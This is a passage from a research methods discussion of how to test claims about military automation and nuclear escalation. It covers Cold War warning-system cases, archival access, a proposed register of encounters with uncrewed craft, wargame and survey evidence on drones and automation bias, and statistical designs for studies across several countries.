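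| Stated reason | In papers from before the decision | More processing capacity and reliability |
| Safeguard refused | Proposal and reason | Separate test computer; no funds |
| Machine's task | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Launch authority | Who could order nuclear use before and after | Unchanged |
| Human checks kept | People and independent data | Duty officers, direct sensor data, three levels of conference |
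| Time used | Minutes from first warning | 3 June 1980: 2 to first alert, 3 to NORAD's "all clear", 33 to end of alert |
| What operators did | Most serious step, and whether they could reverse it | Started bomber engines and launched a command aircraft; reversible |
| Claim (b) | Supports, against or mixed | Mixed: fast first alert, but from a standing rule; later steps came with time to spare |
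| Claim (d) | Supports, against or mixed | Slightly against: no sign of the motive, but no launch function at stake |
| Sources | Type, date, disagreements | Memos and logs from the time, Senate report, audit; accounts differ on the call from SAC |
| Gaps | Known records still closed | NORAD's report on November 1979, closed when the National Security Archive sought it in 2012 |

Two people should fill in each sheet independently. For claim (d), dividing the papers by date would be better still. One coder would read only what officials wrote before the decision and rate how much they feared for the command system, without learning what they decided. Another would code the decision. Otherwise, a coder who knows that a government chose to automate will tend to find fear in its files.

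How Perimeter is coded depends on the source. A coder using Hoffman or Yarynich would code it as a 2, with launch authority pre-delegated to the duty officers. A RAND Corporation report posted on Russia Matters describes a system that allows launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", and a coder who relied only on that report might well enter a 4. On Surikov's account, the automatic trigger counts as a refusal to automate and belongs on a separate sheet. The sheet should keep all three codings with their sources, since an average would not match any system the sources describe.

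### Interviews, and machines that fail strangely

The American side of this history is documented in memos, logs and audits from the time, but the Soviet side relies largely on the later recollections of people involved. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that many of the people they interviewed disliked tape recorders, so some records come from notes and a few from the interviewer's memory. They tried to interview people alone, to stop colleagues influencing one another, but did not always manage it. Surikov was describing in 1993 the rejection of his own design some nine years earlier. Danilevich's account gives his some support, but both men had worked in the same small community and may have been repeating the same version of events.

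This imbalance could bias the results. American files are full of false alarms because American officials recorded them and other Americans forced their disclosure. Similar Soviet failures would leave far less trace, so a careless count would make American automation look more dangerous. American records also cover only one side of each incident. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official could only hope that Moscow had equally good safeguards. Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". However, establishing what Soviet officers saw and how they responded would require Soviet logs from the same dates.

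Another difficulty is that the 427M followed fixed rules, while modern AI systems learn patterns from data. The 427M's failure in June 1980 was recognizable because the numbers it displayed made no sense and differed between command posts. An AI system that misread a real sensor signal might report a plausible attack and send the same report to every command post, which would remove two of the three clues the officers relied on. The 2023 reconstruction adds that calling NORAD helped because its staff could check the sensors, and that a call would help less if the staff didn't know how their own system had reached its assessment.

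The old cases are therefore better evidence about institutions than about error rates. In them, officials refused to pay for a safeguard, a rule made people act before they had made a judgment, and a general staff turned down a machine its engineers had recommended. These things could happen with any technology. Researchers should use the exercises and wargames to estimate how often an officer would catch an AI's mistake.

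### Waiting for the documents

A researcher can usually request a secret American record in two ways. A request under the Freedom of Information Act asks an agency for records on a subject. A request for mandatory declassification review asks it to re-examine a particular document, and if the agency refuses to release it, the researcher can eventually appeal to a panel from several agencies that can overrule the decision. Under a 2009 executive order, most secret records are also automatically declassified after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, such as war plans still in force. A separate law protects information about nuclear weapons design.

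Records requests are slow even when they succeed. *False Nuclear Attack Warning*, on the released-files website The Black Vault, describes the site operator's requests to several agencies about the 3 June alarm. Most replied that they had no documents. The National Archives then took nearly three years to provide 38 pages in two batches.

The review of the 1983 war scare is the best-known example of delayed release. Some Soviet officials had feared that the United States was preparing a surprise attack, perhaps under cover of the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. American intelligence at first doubted that the fear was real. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, reexamined the evidence and concluded in February 1990 that the fear probably had been real. The public could not read the review until October 2015, after the National Security Archive had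 pursued it for more than a decade, and the released version still had deletions.

| Record | Written | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's report on the November 1979 alarm | 1979 | 2013, in full | 34 years |
| Brown's memo on the June 1980 alarms | 1980 | 2012, heavily blacked out; more later | 32 years or more |
| NATO's scenario for Able Archer 83 | 1983 | 2016 | 33 years |
| Review of the 1983 war scare | 1990 | 2015, with deletions | 25 years |
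| Hines's Soviet interviews | 1995 | 2009 | 14 years |

The wait for the review also delayed access to evidence about automation. The review describes a KGB computer model that used about 40,000 weighted items to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, to help judge the danger of a surprise attack. This may be the closest historical parallel to claim (a), that a machine's advice makes leaders more willing to escalate. On the coding sheet, the model's task would be a 1, or a 2 if its output indicated when leaders should worry.

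The review can provide little further evidence because it relies on American intelligence about the KGB. Supporting claim (a) would require meeting minutes showing that Soviet leaders discussed the score and then raised an alert because of it. Minutes showing that they ignored the score, or had already made up their minds, would count against the claim. Any such minutes that were kept are in Moscow.

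## Recording encounters with autonomous and uncrewed systems

Some autonomous and uncrewed craft already meet foreign forces in international waters and airspace, where both sides can observe the encounter. Researchers can study these encounters now, while historians may wait decades for the records of today's decisions to automate. The encounters bear on claim (e), which concerns autonomous craft acting without orders and attacks being blamed on the wrong state. Researchers could test part of the claim by keeping a register of encounters, including uneventful ones, and comparing how governments respond when a craft has a crew and when it does not.

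Uncrewed craft, which have nobody aboard, vary in how autonomous they are. Some are remotely piloted, meaning that a person flies them by radio link. Others follow a route that people programmed before departure. In a fully autonomous craft, software chooses the movements during the trip. Claim (e) is mainly about fully autonomous craft, but hardly any of the well-known incidents involve one.

### What to write down

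The definition of an encounter should not depend on how it ended. Researchers might define one as starting when an uncrewed military craft comes within five nautical miles of another state's forces, or enters waters or airspace that another state claims, and ending once the two sides have been apart for an hour. Aircraft would need a longer distance than ships. Twenty drones that cross a border on the same night would count as one encounter. The register would leave out encounters between states already at war, because Russia and Ukraine would otherwise account for nearly all the entries.

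As with false alarms, researchers can't calculate how often encounters lead to retaliation without counting the uneventful ones. Suppose 1,000 encounters took place in a year and 10 led to retaliation, a rate of 1 per cent. If newspapers reported all 10 but only 90 of the others, a researcher who relied on newspapers would calculate a rate of 10 per cent.

The degree of autonomy is the hardest thing to record. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, another navy can observe an uncrewed craft's position, speed, markings and radio broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. But it can't readily tell whether a person is steering, which state controls the craft, or whether a private contractor is operating it. Coders should therefore record what the other side believed at the time, which matters more for escalation, separately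 from what the owner said later.

Attribution also needs two entries, one for how long a government took to identify which state was responsible and one for how long it took to decide whether that state's leaders had ordered the act.

To record the response to each encounter, researchers could start from the scale that Lin-Greenberg (2022) used in a survey of military officers in *Wargame of Drones*: no action, diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike. A register of encounters would need a few more steps, such as cyberattacks and nuclear alerts. It should also distinguish what a government ordered from what its forces carried out.

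### Coding some real cases

In December 2016 China seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. The glider had just completed a pre-programmed survey route and was returning to its mother ship, the USNS Bowditch, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016). Cronk reports in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that a Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat and took the glider while the Bowditch was trying to recover it and a second one. China said the glider had been spying on its operations, according to Naval Today's *China returns seized US Navy underwater glider*. The United States protested, and China returned the glider four days after taking it. A Chinese spokeswoman credited "quite smooth communication channels" between the two militaries, according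 to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News as *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CENTCOM* describes the aircraft as remotely piloted. Iran's foreign minister said the drone was shot down at 04:05 local time, which matches the time of about 23:35 GMT given by U.S. Central Command (2019). But Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace, while Central Command said it was in international airspace.

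The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) collected the statements made afterward. President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then called them off. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. An official said the planes were already in the air, but Trump later said they were not. A coder should enter "airstrike" as ordered but not carried out, and record both accounts of whether the planes had taken off. According to press reports that Lin-Greenberg cites, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

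US officials knew within hours who had fired, but they were much less sure whether Iran's leaders had meant it. Trump suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it, and three days later Vice President Pence still doubted that the highest levels had authorised the shot. This doubt made retaliation harder to justify, whereas claim (e) relies on the assumption that a government faced with an unexplained act will infer hostile intent.

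An Iranian commander also said his forces had spared an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard that was flying near the drone. If that is true, whether an aircraft had a crew influenced the attacker's choice of target as well as the victim's response.

In March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters flew in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it several times before one of them struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The drone was remotely piloted, and its controllers brought it down in the sea, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States protested and two days later released edited footage from the drone's camera (U.S. European Command, *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage*, 2023).

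Two later cases show how much the coding rules matter. On the night of 9 September 2025, during an attack on Ukraine, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some down. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course, and Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. NATO held consultations and sent more aircraft to its eastern border, but did not strike Russian forces. If Belarus was right, this was the kind of unordered act that claim (e) describes, and the response was defensive.

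On 3 February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. Talks between the two countries went ahead that week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A register that counted any fighting within thirty days as escalation would link the shootdown to the war, even though the two governments had much larger disputes. Coders should count a later action as a response only if orders or official statements connect it to the encounter, and should list doubtful cases separately.

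| Encounter | Control of the craft | What the two sides disputed | Most forceful known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater glider, 2016 | Pre-programmed route | Whether it was spying | Protest; glider returned |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Remotely piloted | Whose airspace it was in | Airstrike ordered and cancelled; cyberattack carried out |
| MQ-9, 2023 | Remotely piloted | Whether the aircraft touched | Protest |
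| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Probably pre-programmed routes | Whether Russia meant it | More NATO aircraft sent to the border |
| Iranian drone, 2026 | Remotely piloted | Whether it threatened the carrier | None clearly connected to the encounter |

In every incident except the Polish case, people seized, hit or shot down a machine that was apparently doing what its owner wanted. The incidents are evidence of how states treat each other's drones, but not of what would happen if a machine did something its owner didn't want.

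An accident without any autonomous craft may be more informative about how a nuclear-armed state reacts to an act nobody ordered. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan, and India described the launch as an accident. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, recall fears that Pakistan might respond in kind. It did not, even though India took two days to explain the launch publicly. The register should include such cases as a comparison group, because they show how a state reacts when people are to blame.

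### A wargame that makes a prediction

The register could test a prediction from Lin-Greenberg's wargame. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which acted as planning cells at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. The aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, with all four people aboard killed. Everything else was identical, and each team had thirty minutes to write a plan for its commander.

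All three teams with crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. The sample was too small for the usual statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group one time in 35.

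The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they chose measures such as fighter escorts, threats of sanctions and a show of force. Players who lost a crew talked about resolve, recovering the bodies and weakening Katunia's air defences.

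The game could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew's death. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 US officers separated the two by varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers favoured a more forceful response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived.

Two real incidents also offer a comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The pair fits the theory well, but a pilot died in the second incident, which was also Russia's second loss in two months.

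A register would give researchers many pairs to compare instead of one. If Lin-Greenberg is right, states will on average respond less forcefully when they lose an uncrewed craft to another state's forces than when they lose a crewed one. Equal or stronger responses would count against that view and in favour of claim (e). The comparison would be misleading if governments sent drones only on missions that matter little to them. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies drones over disputed seas and the United States has sent them to the Baltic states, but researchers should still compare incidents between the same states in the same region.

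The test would need about 2,300 encounters of each kind to distinguish a retaliation rate of 1 per cent for uncrewed craft from 2 per cent for crewed ones, by the formula for comparing two groups of teams. Researchers could use fewer if they compared the average force of the response on a scale, or looked only at shootdowns, where retaliation is more common.

Milder responses don't necessarily make the world safer. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot at drones because they expect little retaliation. If drones halved the chance that a shootdown led to retaliation but states shot down three times as many aircraft, there would be 50 per cent more retaliation. In his later book, he argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A state that takes one of these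 smaller steps can stop there or escalate further. Researchers should therefore publish the number of encounters as well as the rate of escalation.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the register runs for several years and no encounter escalates. The true rate could still be above zero, because rare events often fail to appear in a small sample. If each encounter has probability p of escalating and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no escalation in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

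(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one escalation more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Encounters without escalation | Rates above this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 180 | About 1.7% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A record of 180 encounters without an escalation is compatible with an escalation rate as high as one in 60, or about 1.7 per cent. At 600 encounters a year, that rate would mean ten escalations annually. One escalation among the 180 would raise the upper bound to about 2.6 per cent.

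Encounters are also rarely independent. The attack on the Global Hawk in 2019 followed the shootdown of an MQ-9 over Yemen on 6 June and a failed Iranian shot at another on 13 June, according to USIP. The same leaders were responding to the same dispute each time. If the 180 encounters came from 18 deployments of ten each, with a correlation of 0.5 between encounters in the same deployment, the formula used earlier for members of a team implies that they would provide as much information as about 33 independent encounters. The upper bound would rise from 1.7 to about 9 per cent.

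The record of crewed encounters is also too small to rule out a low rate of escalation to war. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, the historian David Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients. None led to war between the superpowers, but even if all 250 were independent, they would rule out only rates above 1.2 per cent per encounter. The list is still a useful start on a comparison group, although it omits uneventful encounters.

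### Who would do the reporting

Navies already have one tested way of exchanging such information. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes, which led the two countries to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ships must keep a safe distance from those they are watching and must not simulate attacks on them. The two sides also exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

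The annual review continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship that was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

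Lehman also said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. However, he ran one of the two navies, and neither published the counts needed to check this. Each side's annual file of complaints would be valuable to researchers, but it lists only what officers thought worth complaining about, so it leaves out uneventful encounters too.

The United States and China have similar arrangements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that their militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how both sides had followed the rules for air and sea encounters over the past year. The Chinese navy's statement called the talks "candid, practical and constructive" and gave no figures. The two militaries have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to a Chinese television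 report cited in Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026).

Older agreements may not cover drones. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the Russian pilots' behaviour in 2023 would have violated the 1972 agreement if the MQ-9 had had a crew. On that reading, the worst recent collision between Russian and American aircraft falls outside the system for recording such incidents.

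Civil aviation deals better with people's reluctance to report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe errors and near misses in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The scheme works partly because the organisation that collects the reports doesn't punish people. A neutral country or institute could do the same for navies, under an agreement that a report is not an admission of fault. Voluntary reports don't give an incident rate by themselves, but civil aviation also has good records of how many flights take place. Navies would have to supply equivalent records from their own logs.

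Civilian databases of AI incidents are easier to set up because they don't need any government's consent. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions from the public and groups news reports of the same event under one entry. An encounter register should do the same, or it could count one well-publicised shootdown several times. But these databases rely heavily on the press, so they don't record the times a system worked, and journalists seldom learn of a military encounter unless a government tells them.

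The proposal closest to this register is the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would give autonomous craft rules of the road similar to those of 1972. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can see how a craft behaves even though they can't inspect its code, so they can tell whether it is following the rules.

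They also suggest marking craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Honest markings would supply the entry in the register that is hardest to fill in. But a state might gain by lying, and a craft may switch between remote control and autonomy during a voyage. The 2024 CNAS report suggests a narrower and probably more useful signal, sent when the owner has lost control of a craft. An owner whose drone is heading for a foreign warship has a strong reason to send that signal, although a state could also send it falsely to excuse a deliberate approach.

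The proposal is still far from being a working system. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study its feasibility. One participant in the resulting workshop thought people had put more hours of work into the subject that day than in all the time before.

### Why states leave things out

A report of an encounter reveals where a craft was and what its sensors could see, and may also reveal that the owner lost control. CNAS notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how its software or its operators react, and the owner won't want to confirm what the rival learned. An owner can also stay silent more easily about a drone, since there is no pilot for a rival to capture and show on television.

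Governments are much keener to publicise a rival's bad behaviour than their own. The United States released footage of the Black Sea collision in two days because it supported the American account. A public list will therefore over-represent incidents that embarrass someone other than the government that released them.

Reporting may also stop when it matters most. According to the 2024 CNAS report, China has tended to treat military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour and has cut them when relations were poor. A register that depended on annual meetings would have good data from calm years and very little from crises, which would make encounters look safer than they are.

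Open sources can fill some of the gaps. Many ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position, and researchers can compare these signals with satellite images, videos and official statements. Small drones and underwater craft often broadcast nothing, so the method works best for larger systems.

Records from both sides are more valuable still, because they correct each other and also allow an estimate of what both left out. Suppose the American log of one sea has 120 encounters, the Chinese log has 100, and 60 appear in both. The Chinese log contains half of the American encounters. If it also contains half of all encounters, the total is

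120 × 100 / 60 = 200

The two logs together list 160 different encounters, so about 40 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. The method assumes that appearing in one log makes an encounter no more likely to appear in the other. But both navies will tend to notice dramatic encounters, so the true total is probably higher than 200.

To keep the details confidential, both governments could give their logs to a trusted third party, which would match the entries and release only the totals.

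### From an incident at sea to nuclear use

The register would test the part of claim (e) about encounters. If states responded to unordered acts by autonomous craft no more forcefully than to similar acts by crewed ones, that would count against the claim. The most direct evidence for the claim would be cases in which a government used force because it mistook a malfunction for an attack. A few well-documented cases would show that this happens, even if they were too few to estimate how often.

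False blame is harder to study with the register. The time to attribution would show how long governments remain uncertain, and whether they act before they know who was responsible. But if a state blamed the wrong attacker and never discovered the mistake, the register would contain the same error. It would also miss the hacked command systems and faked images that Johnson worries about, unless they involved a vessel or aircraft.

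The figures are very weak evidence about nuclear use. Even 30,000 encounters without a nuclear attack would only rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 encounters. At 1,000 encounters a year, such a record would take thirty years to collect and would still allow a chance of nearly 10 per cent each year that one of them led to nuclear war. Nobody believes the danger is that high, so the data would only rule out rates that people already reject.

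Most encounters also happen in peacetime, and the same collision might end worse during a crisis, as Sagan argued about false alarms. If only ten of 180 calm encounters took place during a crisis, the upper bound for crises would be about 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

The register would be more relevant to nuclear risk if coders marked encounters involving nuclear forces, such as an uncrewed vessel following a missile submarine or a drone approaching an early-warning radar. In those cases, a malfunction could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the other side. Navies would be least willing to report the submarine encounters, because an entry would reveal where the submarine had been and that someone had found it.

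## Repeating studies across countries

Every nuclear crisis involves at least two governments. If AI advice made American officers bolder but had no effect on Chinese ones, a study of Americans alone would give a misleading picture of a crisis over Taiwan. Most participants in the research so far have been American or British. Replication, which means repeating a study with new participants to see whether the result holds, is more useful here if some of the new participants come from countries on the other side of a potential crisis.

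In the International Crisis Wargame, for example, 71 per cent of the 580 players were American. Only 20 of the 115 teams played at a site outside the United States: twelve in Argentina, five in Norway and three in Thailand, none of which has nuclear weapons. Another sixteen played online. Schneider and colleagues ask how different cultures would play the game.

The Argentine teams went on nuclear alert much more often than those at Tufts University, but the difference could be due to chance. If all twelve sessions in the series had the same underlying alert rate, chance would still produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. The test behind that figure is approximate because some sessions had only two or three teams. The existing data is also too limited to show whether the cyber exploit affected Argentine players differently, because only four of their teams played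 without it.

### One task in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the closest thing to an international test of automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples in China and Russia included only city residents.

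The West Point cadets later did the same task. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could usually change their answer after hearing the recommendation of an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

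Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

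The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 on an index from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16 per cent appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the same coefficients give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches to the right answer has used the machine well.

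The study also provides less evidence about national differences than readers might expect from its nine samples. The main analysis gives each country its own average rate of switching but assumes that AI background has the same effect everywhere, so it can't show whether the curve holds in China. One polling company ran the survey in the United States and Russia and another in the other seven countries. An apparent difference between American and Chinese respondents could therefore come from how the two companies recruit people.

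The later experiment with West Point cadets has a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians of similar age and education, while the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often. But the cadets attended an American academy and took the survey in 2025, whereas the civilians came from all nine countries and took it in 2022, around the time that chatbots became popular. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. Comparing the cadets only with the American civilians would remove the difference in nationality, but it would leave fewer than 80 civilians if the 702 were spread evenly across the countries.

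### Whether the public can stand in for officials

Researchers can survey the Chinese or Russian public far more easily than they can recruit Chinese or Russian generals. How much these surveys help depends on whether officials react to an experimental treatment as ordinary people do.

In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined the results of experiments on both political elites and the public. He compared 162 pairs of treatment effects. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in 39 pairs (24 per cent), and in only 19 (12 per cent) after he corrected for the large number of comparisons.

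Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived most of their checks, but that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will appear to react alike. Of the 30 treatments that significantly affected elites, 19 had a significantly different effect on the public. That share is probably too high, because effects selected for being significant are more likely to have been exaggerated by chance. Even so, the 12 per cent figure is weaker evidence that elites react like everyone else than it first appears.

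Groups that react alike can also differ in their baseline attitudes, and on nuclear weapons they often seem to. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* compared German citizens with members of the German parliament and found important gaps, including on nuclear use. In the Cold War games that Pauly studied, senior officials were much more cautious than students.

The same reaction to AI advice can look larger or smaller depending on how many people supported a nuclear strike beforehand. Suppose the advice doubles the odds that a person supports one. If 40 per cent of the public supported a strike before the advice, 57 per cent would afterwards, a rise of 17 percentage points. If 5 per cent of officials did, the figure would rise to 9.5 per cent, an increase of less than 5 points. Researchers therefore need to register whether they will measure effects in odds or percentage points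 before they compare officials with the public, or one country with another.

### Two countries and one significant result

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British parliamentarians and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. They varied the level of public support for nuclear strikes in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Effect of high public support |
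|---|---|
| Nuclear first use after an Iranian chemical attack | Participants more willing to endorse a strike, and more likely to expect one |
| Retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike | Significant among British officials, but not among American officials or British parliamentarians |
| Nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible |

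To show that two countries differ, researchers have to test the difference itself, not just whether each country's effect is significant. The North Korean result, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes it, could easily mislead readers into thinking that British officials are influenced by public opinion and American ones are not. Suppose high public support raises approval of retaliation by 10 points among British officials and by 6 among Americans, each with a standard error of 4 points. The British effect is significant, at 2.5 times its standard error, and the American effect is not, at 1.5 times. But the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so it is not evidence of a national difference.

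The study also told participants what the public wanted, but real leaders may be wrong about this. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that American foreign-policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A study in several countries should therefore ask players what they believe their public would accept. In the third scenario, the people judging India's threats were British and American, whereas in a real crisis they would be Pakistani officials.

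### A protocol for several sites

The three-arm game would be a good candidate for a study in several countries. Its teams receive escalatory advice from an AI system, the same advice from human staff, or no advice. Hosting a game abroad is practical, since the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative already publishes the materials for the International Crisis Wargame so that others can run it. But if each host adapts the game freely, researchers won't be able to tell whether differences in the results come from the countries or from changes to the game.

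Teams at every site would therefore play a common core scenario, with the same invented countries, forces, menu of actions, time limit and advice. Researchers could add a local scenario at their own site, but only after the core one, so that it couldn't influence the main results. For example, Indian and Pakistani teams might play opposite sides of a crisis over Kashmir. Players will still associate the invented countries with their own history, so the researchers should ask afterwards which real countries they had in mind.

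Researchers usually check a translation by back-translation. One person translates the briefing into Mandarin, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches plain mistakes but can miss differences in meaning. For example, the usual Chinese term for deterrence, *weishe*, can also cover compelling an opponent to do something, but it would be translated back as "deterrence" and look correct. Pilot players should therefore explain the important passages in their own words.

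Language may also have its own effect, as it did when Touchent gave language models the same game in English and Japanese. Researchers can test this with bilingual players, for example by randomly assigning half the Indian teams to play in English and half in Hindi. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the language rather than the country.

Institutions should have local names, because "National Security Council" means little to a player who knows the Central Military Commission. But local names can also lead players to follow local decision rules. An American team may let its president decide alone, while a Chinese team looks for agreement. The core scenario should set one decision rule for all teams, such as having the leader decide after hearing the others. Teams could follow their own country's practice in the local scenario.

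Outcomes should also be defined in a way that works across countries. "Going on alert" describes different steps in a country that keeps missiles ready to fire and in one that, like China or India, typically stores its warheads separately. A definition based on function, such as any order that shortens the time needed to launch a nuclear weapon, would be easier to apply in both. One of the two people who code each plan should come from the players' country and the other from elsewhere.

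Before the first game, the researchers would register one analysis plan for all the sites. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that also followed a registered plan. In January 2026, one company asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, the same six questions about military AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. One registered prediction was wrong, since people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, not less. The survey measured attitudes, which may not predict what anyone would do in a crisis, but it shows that researchers can carry out one registered plan in both China and Taiwan.

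### Separating countries from chance

Even if AI advice had exactly the same effect everywhere, the measured effects would differ from country to country. A multilevel model estimates how much of the variation is real. It treats the true effect in each country as the average effect plus a national deviation, and the measured effect as the true one plus chance error:

measured effect = average effect + national deviation + chance error

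If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error in each country, the measured effects should have a variance of about τ² + s². Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the observed variance.

Suppose six countries each provide 93 teams per arm, so that s is about 7 percentage points. These invented results show the rise in nuclear alerts with AI advice compared with human advice:

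| Country | Measured rise in alerts |
|---|---|
| Russia | 22 points |
| United States | 18 |
| Pakistan | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 12 |
| India | 9 |
| China | 4 |

The variance of these six results is about 41, and chance alone would produce about 49 (7²), so the best estimate of τ² is zero. The data support an average rise of 13 points and provide no evidence that the countries differ. They would not justify a newspaper report that AI makes Russians five times as reckless as the Chinese. A standard test would detect a national difference only if the standard deviation of the six results were more than about 10 points, and here it is 6.4.

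When countries really do differ somewhat, the model moves each country's estimate towards the average. If τ were also 7 points, chance and real differences would contribute equally to the variation, so the model would move each estimate halfway, and Russia's 22 would become 17.5. This keeps researchers from taking the most extreme country's result at face value, which matters because extreme results attract the most attention.

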